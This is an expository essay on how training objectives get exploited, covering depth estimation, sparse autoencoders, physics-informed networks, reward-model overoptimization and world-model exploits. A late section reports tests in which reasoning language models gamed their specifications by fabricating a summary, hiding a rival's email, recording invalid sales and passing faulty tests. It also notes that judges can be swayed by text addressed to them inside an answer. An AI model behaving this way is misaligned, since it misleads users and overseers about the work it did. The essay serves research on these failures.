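Self-driving cars and robots need the distances to objects around them, but measured distances are expensive to collect. *Unsupervised Learning of Depth and Ego-Motion from Video* (Zhou, Brown and colleagues, 2017) trains two networks on ordinary video instead. A depth network takes one frame and outputs a distance for every pixel. A pose network takes neighbouring frames and estimates how the camera moved between them. The distances and the motion determine where each point of the frame should appear in a neighbouring frame. The system rebuilds the original frame from the colours at those places and uses the pixel difference between the rebuilt and original frames as the loss. The depth map that people want is only an intermediate output of this process.

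The geometry assumes that nothing moves except the camera. If the camera drives straight ahead by a distance $t$, a stationary point at distance $D$ that was $x$ pixels from the centre of the picture moves outward to

$$x' = x\,\frac{D}{D - t}$$

If a camera moves one metre forward towards a parked car 20 metres ahead, a point on the car that was 100 pixels from the image centre moves to about 105. If the car is travelling at the camera's speed, the point stays at 100, which the formula gives only if $D$ is infinite. Predicting the correct distance therefore gives a higher loss than predicting an infinite one.

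Other speeds cause smaller errors. If the car moves forward by $u$ while the camera moves by $t$, the distance that rebuilds the frame best is

$$D' = D\,\frac{t}{t - u}$$

A car moving in the same direction as the camera at half its speed appears twice as far away as it is, and one at 90% of the camera's speed appears ten times as far away. An oncoming car at the camera's speed appears at half its actual distance. A trained network won't reproduce these errors exactly, because it estimates distance from a car's appearance and has also learned from parked cars.

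### Allowing the system to ignore pixels

To deal with moving objects, Zhou and colleagues trained a further network, which outputs an "explainability" mask. It multiplies each pixel's error $e$ by a number $E$ between 0 and 1, so that the system can discount pixels it can't explain. This created a new shortcut, since a mask of zeros everywhere "perfectly minimizes the loss" however bad the depth map is. The researchers added another term to discourage low values of $E$. With their weight of 0.2, and if both terms are averaged in the same way, the loss for one pixel is

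$$E e - 0.2 \ln E$$

The best mask value is $E = 1$ for errors up to 0.2 and $E = 0.2/e$ above that, so a pixel with an error of 0.4 counts half. The weight determines how large an error must be before discounting it lowers the total loss.

Whether masking a pixel lowers the total loss depends on the size of the error there, not its cause, so an error from a moving car is treated the same as an equally large error from a badly estimated lamp post. Zhou and colleagues found that the mask tended to cover thin structures, which the depth network estimated poorly. A lower weight on the penalty for masking would let the mask hide more of these failures, while a higher weight would bring more errors from moving cars back into the loss.

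The mask reduced the average depth error on KITTI, a standard collection of driving recordings, from 22.1% to 20.8% of the true distance. Zhou and colleagues think the gain was modest partly because most KITTI scenes contain little movement. *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2018) reports that a later version of Zhou and colleagues' code left out the mask and performed better.

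Monodepth2, the system that Godard and colleagues built, replaces the learned mask with a fixed rule. It compares the error after rebuilding the frame with the error from using the neighbouring frame unchanged:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e_{\text{rebuilt}} < e_{\text{unchanged}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The loss ignores pixels with $\mu = 0$. A car moving at the camera's speed already matches without any rebuilding, so the rule leaves it out, along with whole frames when the camera is stopped at a traffic light. The full system had an error of 11.5%, compared with 12.0% without any mask and 12.3% with a reimplementation of Zhou and colleagues' learned mask.

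In principle, the fixed rule has the same loophole. If the depth network's estimates always produced a worse match than the unchanged frame, the rule would drop every pixel and the reconstruction loss would be zero. But the rule either keeps or drops each pixel, so it provides no gradient towards that state, whereas training could gradually lower the loss by shrinking the learned mask.

The rule doesn't cover all moving cars. If a car moves at 90% of the camera's speed, rebuilding the frame with ten times the car's correct distance still gives a better match than leaving the frame unchanged, so the car stays in the loss with the wrong distance. Guizilini, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Semantically-Guided Representation Learning for Self-Supervised Monocular Depth*, still found infinite depths in a system that used this kind of masking. They changed the training data instead of adding another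 loss term. A point low in the picture would have to be underground if it were very far away, so they looked for images in which the trained network had placed more than 10 pixels well below the road. They removed these images, about 5% of the training set, and retrained the network from scratch.

The error for cars fell from 20.0% to 17.7%, and for motorcycles from 9.1% to 6.9%. The error averaged over all pixels fell only from 10.3% to 10.2%, because the affected objects fill a small part of each picture. A serious failure on the objects a driver most needs to avoid can therefore have little effect on the average.

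A second camera removes the problem, because two cameras a known distance apart can take their pictures at the same moment, so a car has no time to move between them. Godard and colleagues' system had an error of 10.9% when trained on such pairs, and 10.6% when trained on both these pairs and ordinary video. But paired recordings are less common than ordinary video, and *The Fourth Monocular Depth Estimation Challenge* (2025) still describes moving objects as a serious concern for ordinary video. *UM-Depth* (2025) points out that networks that outline moving objects can supply better masks, but that they need labelled data and extra preparation.

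### A smoothness term with no minimum

Video from one camera also doesn't determine the overall scale. In the formula for $x'$, doubling both $D$ and $t$ changes nothing, so the reconstruction loss is the same for a street and for a perfect miniature of it. This ambiguity is fairly harmless because researchers can rescale the depth map afterwards.

The scale ambiguity became harmful when designers added a smoothness term. They needed one because almost any predicted distance reconstructs a blank wall correctly, and a penalty on abrupt changes spreads information from the wall's edges across its surface. The penalty usually applies to the *inverse depth*, $1/D$. *Learning Depth from Monocular Videos using Direct Methods* (Wang, Buenaposada and colleagues, 2017) showed that this leaves the total loss without a minimum. As in the two-weight composition with the penalty $\lambda z^2$, shrinking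 the intermediate output, here the inverse depth, always lowers the penalty, and the reconstruction stays the same if the camera's motion scales to match.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the inverse depths shrank from one epoch to the next, and training broke down before the 15th. Lowering $\lambda$ would only have delayed this, since the reconstruction term doesn't oppose the shrinking. They instead divided each inverse depth map by its own mean before calculating the loss, so that the map's overall scale no longer affected the loss. The depth error fell from 21.3% (measured before the breakdown) to 15.5%. With the normalisation in place, replacing the pose network with a calculation that has no trainable weights gave an error of 15.9%, so removing a trained component did not help by itself. Combining the network and the calculation gave 15.1%.

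Dividing by the mean prevents the whole map from shrinking, but part of it can still shrink. Suppose a region accounts for 5% of the total inverse depth but 20% of the roughness. Halving its inverse depth lowers the mean by 2.5% and the total roughness by 10%, so the normalised penalty falls by about 8%. On a blank wall, this change barely increases the reconstruction term. *Unsupervised Learning of Depth, Optical Flow and Pose with Occlusion* (2020) reports this failure late in training, when the inverse depth still approached zero in areas without texture or where the lighting changed.

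### Shrinkage in sparse autoencoders

The same kind of trade affects a tool for studying language models. Many researchers think that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations, with far more concepts than there are numbers in an activation. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover these directions. From an activation $x$, its encoder computes a strength $f_i \ge 0$ for each of thousands of *latents*, most of which should be zero. The decoder then adds up the corresponding directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength. The usual loss is

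$$L = \Big\| x - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The right-hand term penalises active latents, so that a short list of concepts represents each activation. Researchers interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it.

This loss has the same scaling loophole, since smaller strengths with longer directions give the same reconstruction and a lower penalty. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) explains that designers close the loophole by fixing the length of every $d_i$ at 1. Even with this constraint, the penalty still distorts the strengths.

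With a single latent and a positive number $x$ to reconstruct, the loss for a strength $a$ is $(x - a)^2 + \lambda|a|$. For positive $a$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-2(x - a) + \lambda = 0, \qquad a = x - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

If $x$ is less than $\lambda/2$, the best strength is zero. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of strength 1 is estimated as 0.5, which has a loss of 0.75, while the accurate estimate has a loss of 1. This underestimate is called *shrinkage*, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) traces it to a property of such penalties that Tibshirani described in 1996.

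Retuning the weight $\lambda$ can't separate its two effects. Lowering it reduces the shrinkage, but also lowers the threshold $\lambda/2$ below which weak signals are set to zero, so more latents are active.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. One part of their encoder decides which latents are active, another estimates how strong they are, and the penalty applies only to the first. Because a yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient, they needed another loss term, which rewards the deciding part for outputs that can reconstruct the activation by themselves. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that it can't distort the real one. The design removed shrinkage at typical settings and needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction, but each training step took up to 50% more computation.

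Another design, *TopK*, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest latents for each activation. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compared it with the ordinary design. The researchers fixed which latents were active in each trained autoencoder, then adjusted only their strengths to minimise the reconstruction error. For the ordinary autoencoder, this closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the strengths by nearly a quarter on average. For TopK, the average strength didn't change, as expected if the penalty had caused the shrinkage.

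### How one latent absorbs another

A more serious distortion affects which concepts the latents represent. Let $u$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v$ the direction for the word "short", where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Whenever "short" appears, both features are present, so the activation is $u + v$.

If each feature has its own latent, both latents are active at strength 1 on "short" and the penalty is $2\lambda$. If the second latent instead has the merged direction $(u + v)/\sqrt{2}$, it alone reconstructs $u + v$ at strength $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$. The "starts with S" latent then stays off for "short" but remains on for other words that start with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption* and proved that it lowers the loss when one feature appears only together with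 another.

The researchers demonstrated this with artificial data containing four features. When the features appeared independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature appeared only alongside another, the autoencoder merged those two and represented the other two correctly. The broad feature appeared in 25% of the inputs and the narrow one in 5%. Ignoring shrinkage, the average penalty for these two features is $0.30\lambda$ with separate latents and about $0.27\lambda$ with absorption. Since both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, absorption has the lower loss for every positive $\lambda$.

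Absorption also occurs in real language models. In an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to track words starting with S. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.81. But it was off for "short", and a latent for that word was on instead. The "short" latent's direction contained only about a fifth as much of "starts with S", but it activated about five times as strongly, so its contribution was similar. Deleting the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent removed nearly all of that latent's effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

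Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had published. Varying the number of latents or the sparsity didn't eliminate it. First-letter latents in very sparse autoencoders tended to miss many words but were usually right when active, while those in less sparse autoencoders missed fewer words but gave more false alarms. Someone who relied on such a latent to detect deceptive behaviour, for instance, could overlook whole categories of it, even if every example that activates the latent looks right.

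The remedies for shrinkage don't help with absorption, because it also reduces the number of active latents. In a TopK autoencoder, using one latent for "short" instead of two leaves room for another latent to be active. *C²R* (2026) notes that absorption persists in a more flexible version of TopK, which limits the number of active latents across a whole batch instead of for each activation.

### Nested dictionaries and hedging

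*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds reconstruction terms that discourage absorption. The latents form nested groups, and each group has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. Suppose the smallest group contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". When "short" appears, this group has a squared error of 1 if its latent is on and 2 if it is off. Absorption turns the latent off, which adds 1 to the loss and lowers the penalty by only $0.59\lambda$. On artificial data like Chanin and colleagues', the nested design recovered the true features where an ordinary autoencoder showed absorption.

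The argument depends on the broad feature being in a smaller group than the narrow one. If both are in the same groups, the nested terms don't oppose absorption. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the design substantially reduced absorption on a benchmark using Gemma-2-2B while keeping reconstructions competitive, but it didn't fully solve the problems of sparse autoencoders. *C²R*, however, describes the design as compromising reconstruction accuracy.

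Small groups can also create a different distortion. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that when an autoencoder has too few latents to represent every feature, the reconstruction term itself favours mixing correlated ones. With the frequencies from Chanin and colleagues' example, "starts with S" appears alone in 20% of inputs and with "short" in 5%. If there is only one latent, and its direction makes an angle $\theta$ with $u$, the squared error is lowest when

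$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times 0.05}{0.20} = 0.5$$

The best direction is therefore tilted about 13 degrees towards "short", and the latent represents neither feature exactly. The small groups in a nested autoencoder have few latents by design, so loss terms that discourage absorption may cause more of this mixing. *Feature Hedging* also tested features that tend not to appear together. Raising the sparsity penalty didn't prevent the mixing, but giving the autoencoder enough latents did.

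Another design, OrtSAE, penalises latents whose directions are similar. This would discourage the merged direction, which is only 45 degrees from $u$. *C²R* argues that this penalty addresses absorption only indirectly, because the problem lies in which latents are active, so its method penalises redundant activity instead. OrtSAE's penalty may also separate directions that the language model represents as similar, and choosing its weight means deciding how much of that distortion to accept.

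### Equations with an empty solution

A single network can be affected too. A *physics-informed neural network* learns a function that satisfies a physical equation. Engineers measure how badly the network violates the equation at many sampled points and add a weighted term for its errors at the boundary or the starting time. *ProPINN* (2025) uses the example of a quantity $u$ that drifts along a line at speed 50:

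$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + 50\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = 0$$

If $u$ starts as the wave $\sin x$, the correct solution is the moving wave $\sin(x - 50t)$. But $u = 0$ everywhere also satisfies the equation, and only the loss term for the starting time distinguishes the two.

A network that hasn't yet learned the motion faces a poor exchange rate. Suppose it can produce only a stationary wave $A \sin x$. The average squared violation of the equation is $1250A^2$, and the starting error is $(1 - A)^2/2$. With a weight $\lambda$ on the starting error, the best height is

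$$A = \frac{\lambda}{2500 + \lambda}$$

For $\lambda = 1$ the height is 0.0004, which is nearly the empty solution. Raising $\lambda$ to 2500 increases the height to 0.5, but the wave still doesn't move. Basir and Senocak (2022), in *Critical Investigation of Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks*, likewise attribute poor results to loss terms whose scales aren't comparable. A related paper, *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022), adds that this weight can't be tuned without validation data or prior knowledge of the solution, which is often what engineers are trying to find.

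Engineers can instead build the starting condition into the function, for example by writing $u = \sin x + t\,N(x, t)$, where $N$ is the network. This is always correct at $t = 0$, so $u$ can no longer be zero everywhere. But $u$ can still fall to nearly zero just after the start, and if this happens between sampled points, the fall barely affects the loss. The 2022 paper on mitigating failures treats the boundary conditions as constraints during optimisation and reports improvements of several orders of magnitude on benchmark problems, though the method's developers ran these tests themselves.

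*Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling* (2022) explains how an empty solution can spread. The correct solution has to extend inward from the boundary during training, and if some interior points reach zero first, nearby points tend to do the same. The violation of the equation is low in both the correct and the empty regions, and high only where they meet. The paper proposes concentrating the sampled points where the violation is high. *On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems* (2022) lists other remedies, such as choosing initial network weights that make flat functions less likely and giving more weight to points near the known conditions. *ProPINN* argues that such methods do not address a weakness of the architecture, which optimises each sampled point independently of its neighbours, and changes the architecture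 instead.

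## What happens when one network is optimised against another network's score?

Engineers can write a formula for how rough a depth map is or how unbalanced a router is, but not for how helpful an answer is or how realistic a photograph looks. They therefore often train one network to score outputs and another to raise the score. The scorer makes mistakes, and an output that benefits from a mistake can score as well as one that is better. A frozen scorer keeps the same mistakes throughout training, while one that trains alongside the other network can correct some of them, although the network it scores is changing too.

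### Selecting for quality and for error

Let $V$ be the true value of an output and $X$ the scorer's error, so that the score is $U = V + X$. The simplest way to optimise against a scorer is *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model generates $n$ outputs and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The selected output tends to have a positive error even if the errors average zero, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

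Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero. The expected true value of an output with score $u$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

If the two variances are equal, the true value is on average half the score. The score is therefore too high on average, but the highest-scoring output is still the best choice.

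Rare, very large errors change this. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) compares several kinds of error, including an exponential one and a heavy-tailed *power law*, for outputs whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An output of value $v$ reaches a score of $m$ only if its error is at least $m - v$. With exponential errors, a good output is more likely than a bad one to reach $m$ by the same factor, however high $m$ is. The average value of the selected outputs therefore levels off, and stricter selection stops helping but does no harm.

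When scoring errors follow a power law, a better output's advantage disappears as the score required for selection rises. If the probability of an error above $x$ falls as $x^{-2.5}$, an output of value 1 is 5.7 times as likely to reach a score of 2 as an output of value 0, but only 1.3 times as likely to reach a score of 11. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected outputs first rises and then falls back towards 0.5, the average under random selection.

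El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the levelling-off a weak Goodhart effect and the fall a strong one. They also give a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the score has a correlation of $\rho$ with the true value, keeping less than a fraction $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ of the outputs can be counterproductive. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%. Lowering it to 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule assumes that the errors are independent of the true value. If the worst outputs have the largest errors, selection can do unlimited damage.

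### How a limited budget turns improvement into decline

The true value can rise and then fall even when the scorer's errors aren't random. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains this geometrically for agents in small simulated worlds. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Let $\eta$ list how often a policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less, and let $R$ list the corresponding rewards. The policy's expected reward is $J = \eta \cdot R$, the sum of each frequency multiplied by its reward. The possible values of $\eta$ form a shape with flat sides, because an agent that does one thing more often has to do something else less often.

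For example, suppose a cleaning robot spends a share $x$ of its time on the kitchen and a share $y$ on the hall, with $x + y \le 1$. Its owner values $2x + y$, but the scorer's reward is $x + 2y$. Training starts at $x = y = 0.2$ and moves in the direction that raises the score fastest, adding two minutes in the hall for every extra minute in the kitchen. The score and the owner's value both rise until the robot has no idle time left, at $x = 0.4$ and $y = 0.6$. After that, the score can rise only if the robot moves time from the kitchen to the hall.

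| | Time in kitchen | Time in hall | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| No idle time left | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Highest score | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Real problems have many such limits, and each one that training reaches can redirect it so that the true reward falls. This is more likely when the true reward and the proxy, treated as directions in the space of frequencies, have a large angle between them.

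If designers know that this angle is at most $\theta$, they can stop in time. Karwowski and colleagues proved that they should stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1} - \eta_i\|} < \sin\theta \, \|R_1\|$$

Here $R_1$ is the part of the proxy reward that the choice of policy can affect, and $J_1$ is its expected total. The left side is the score gained per unit of distance. If a step makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy, this gain is $\|R_1\|\cos\varphi$. The step's angle with the true reward could be as large as $\varphi + \theta$. The step lowers the true reward if its angle with the true reward exceeds 90 degrees, which is possible exactly when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. For the robot, the threshold is 1.34. The gain is 2.24 while there is idle time and 0.71 afterwards, so the rule stops training at the best point on its path.

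The rule is so cautious that, even if the score had been exactly right, stopping there would have given up a fifth of the highest possible reward. In experiments on grid worlds and randomly generated decision problems, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The experiments used randomly drawn pairs of rewards, so the 19.3% does not estimate how often learned scorers fail. Designers also have to supply $\theta$, and the guarantee no longer holds if they set it too low.

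### Reward models and the peak in quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by researchers at OpenAI, measured the same rise and fall in language models. The experiments used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges, because human judgements are expensive. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned from the labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

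The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting model, the gold scores fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes how much the proxy helps at the start, and $\beta$ describes how quickly it becomes misleading. Both differ between the two methods. According to the formulas, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n sampling and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. It returns to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples per question, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

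Larger proxy models and more labels gave a higher peak. The proxies learned hardly anything from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same distance, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy score can't explain the fall, because with such errors the true value would keep rising with the score. The researchers think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. But the gold scorer is also a network, and the experiment doesn't measure any mistakes that scorer makes about people's preferences.

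### A game in which the monsters stop firing

A learned simulation can also act as a scorer, since the reward depends on what it predicts. People use such simulations partly because they can run faster than the real environment, as Dharna and colleagues point out. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained their Doom controller entirely inside a learned copy of one level. The player must dodge fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. An average of 750 counts as solving the level.

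The simulation was trained on 10,000 games played at random. One network compressed each frame into a short code, and a second predicted the next code and whether the player had died. Both networks were then frozen, and the controller's 1,088 weights were optimised for the longest survival in the simulation. The controller also received the second network's internal state, which made the simulation's weaknesses easier to exploit. It could keep monsters from firing and make half-formed fireballs disappear.

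The simulation gives probabilities for what happens next and draws from them. A *temperature* $\tau$ sets how random the draws are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and then tested each one in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
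| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so it got a nearly perfect score without learning anything. Its score fell from over 2,000 in the simulation to under 200 in the real game, a drop far too large to be due to chance. At 1.15, the simulation was harder and less predictable than the real game, and the controller did better in the real game than in the simulation. Above that, the simulation became too difficult to learn from. The scores at 1.15 varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 556, so the exact best temperature is uncertain.

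Randomness in the simulation helps because it makes exploits less reliable, and an exploit has to work reliably to raise the average score. But engineers can find the right amount of randomness only by testing controllers in the real environment, since the controller with the highest simulated score performed worst there.

### Generators with little variety

In a generative adversarial network, the discriminator keeps learning while the generator trains against it, which removes some mistakes that a fixed discriminator would keep. But the generator's term in the loss is an average over single images, so it doesn't compare generated images with each other. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator would get the lowest loss by producing only the image that the discriminator scores as most realistic. *Mode collapse* occurs when a generator produces only a few kinds of image.

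Suppose half the real photographs show cats and half show dogs, and the generator produces only perfect cats. The best discriminator then gives each cat a one-in-three chance of being real, because generated cats outnumber real ones two to one, and gives each dog a probability of 1. Both networks train on the quantity $V$, which the generator is trained to lower. $V$ is about −0.95 for this collapse and −1.39 for an even mixture of cats and dogs, so the full contest favours variety as long as the discriminator is at its best.

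When the discriminator scores dogs as more realistic than cats, the quickest way for a generator that produces cats to lower its loss is to switch to dogs. The discriminator then learns to score dogs lower, and the generator can switch back. Designers can let the discriminator examine several images together, so that it can mark down a batch of near-identical cats for lack of variety, which the original loss didn't take into account.

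### Encoders that get past their own adversary

An adversary can also learn to detect information that designers want to remove. For example, a company might want to analyse job applications without using the applicants' race or gender. An encoder $h$ turns a text into a list of numbers, a classifier $c$ predicts the label $y$ from that list, and an adversary tries to predict the protected attribute $z$ from the same list. The encoder and classifier minimise

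$$L(c(h(x)), y) - L(\text{adv}(h(x)), z)$$

while the adversary minimises its own error. If the adversary can do no better than guess, the attribute appears to be gone.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether adversarial training really removes a protected attribute from an encoder's output. They trained encoders on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the author's race, gender and age group. (The race labels were assigned automatically from location and wording, so they partly measure dialect.) After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new network, the *attacker*, to recover the attribute. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and used the same data.

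In the test with sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The attacker reached 56.0%, and 59.7% with tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without an adversary, an attacker reached 64.5%, so adversarial training removed some of the information about race. It had less effect for gender, where the attacker's accuracy fell only from 60.1% to 58.5%.

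The encoder only has to defeat the current version of the adversary. In an extreme case, it could represent the attribute by a single number and reverse the number's sign whenever the adversary had learned to predict the attribute from it. The adversary would have to keep relearning the sign, while an attacker trained on the frozen encoder would recover the attribute perfectly. Elazar and Goldberg don't claim that their encoders did this. They found that the attackers' reliable successes tended to involve rarer words, which may have appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to hide what they reveal.

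*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) found the same problem in systems that estimate age. The adversary's predictions became less accurate during training, but a separately trained logistic regression could still recover a considerable amount about the attributes. As with the tweets, it recovered less than it did without adversarial training.

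A fresh attacker can also miss information if the designers test it only on the dataset as a whole. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested representations of Adult, a standard collection of census records. Making the representation independent of a demographic attribute lowered the AUC for recovering that attribute from 0.93 to about 0.57. But within one of the income classes the system was meant to predict, the AUC was still 0.85. This is possible if a high value in the representation indicates one group among people with high incomes and the other group among people with low incomes, because the two patterns then cancel out overall. Making the representation independent within each class lowered the highest within-class AUC to 0.56, although the overall AUC rose slightly, to about 0.62.

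### Training on a majority vote

Language models can also supply their own score. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, a model answers a question many times, and training treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it. The method needs no answer key, and it often helps at first because a majority vote is usually more accurate than a single attempt.

Suppose a model answers one question correctly 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong answers. The correct answer nearly always wins the vote, so training raises its share towards 100%. On another question, the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and a single wrong answer 50% of the time. The wrong answer nearly always wins, so training drives the correct answer's share towards zero. Average accuracy over the two questions rises from 35% to 50%, which is what the vote would have given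 before training, even though the model no longer gets the second question right.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a general version of this. If the reward goes to the answer that the model was most likely to give, training raises the probability of that answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. Every model that always gives the same answer to a question receives full reward, so among such models the loss does not favour right answers over wrong ones. The answer that training settles on depends on the starting model, unless learning from other questions changes which answer is most likely.

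*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model's majority answer is wrong much more often on harder mathematics questions. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on its own majority answers to problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Hardly any of those answers were correct. Agreement between the model's attempts still rose to almost 100%, and accuracy fell to zero. Sampling more attempts made training more stable in another experiment, but it can't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

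*From the Inside Out* (2026) compares training with majority voting to training with the true answers, which separates the effect of the vote from that of training in general. With a larger Qwen model and the 2024 AIME, agreement rose much faster under majority voting, but the extra agreement did not improve accuracy.

When training rewards answers that match the majority vote, a wrong majority does limited harm at first. *TRUER* (2026) explains that an incorrect answer that differs from the incorrect majority still correctly receives zero. Suppose three of ten attempts give the same wrong answer, two give the right one and five make scattered errors. Only five rewards are mistaken, those for the three majority answers and the two right ones. But training on the vote removes the disagreement that limits the harm. If the wrong answer's share rises to nine in ten, at least nine of the ten rewards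 are mistaken.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the same early improvement and later collapse. High agreement during training is therefore a poor sign of success and needs to be checked against at least some questions with known answers.

### Model judges and reasoning models

Engineers also use general language models as judges, giving them written instructions instead of training a reward model. A judge can give too much credit for length, confident wording or a tidy layout, and training then strengthens those features even where they don't improve the answer. Judges are more vulnerable than other scorers to text addressed to them within an answer, such as a claim that an expert has already checked it. A judge built from a similar model may also share the misconceptions of the model it grades.

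Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning gamed their specifications more often than their predecessors in the tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. These used eight settings:

| Setting | What counted as gaming the specification |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Leaving out the feedback link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones |
| Data entry | Making up a summary of a missing article |
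| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant |
| Sales | Recording invalid sales to reach a quota |
| Programming (easy and hard) | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Choosing a wrong answer that would score highly |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action that would earn a high reward |

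Grok 4 gamed its specification most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Among the four pairs of models compared before and after reinforcement learning, the rate of gaming rose least for OLMo-3, whose earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of other models. The rate rose by 56% from DeepSeek V3 to R1, and by more in the Mistral and Qwen pairs. Rates rose in seven of the eight settings. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings, which include data entry, and 43% in the others.

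The larger rise in programming is consistent with models learning exploits from flawed tests during training, but the researchers couldn't inspect the training data. The results show a tendency that could make any scorer less reliable, but they don't measure how often models exploit neural scorers, because most of the checks in these settings were fixed rules.

Letting models reason more had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed their specifications more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Instructions made more difference. When the prompt told models to skip impossible data-entry tasks, the rate of gaming fell below 3% for every model except Grok, where it fell to 7%. Telling models not to use the specific exploit almost eliminated invalid sales but had less effect in programming. Outside a test, designers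 would rarely know the exploit in advance.

### How far do penalties, ensembles and fresh scorers help?

The usual safeguard in language models is a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that this penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, but the proxy score was higher with it. The paper cautions that this result may depend on its training settings.

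The penalty can also fail in principle. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that heavy-tailed rewards allow a model to reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence. Suppose the starting model's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A new model could behave identically except that it exceeds $t$ with probability $10/t$. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward, however large $t$ is, and the divergence is roughly

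$$\frac{10}{t} \ln(10t)$$

For $t = 1{,}000$ this is 0.09, and for $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ it is 0.00016. If scoring errors produce these huge rewards, the model is hardly better than the one it started from, because almost all its outputs are the same as that model's. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a model, and limiting the reward for any single output rules such a model out.

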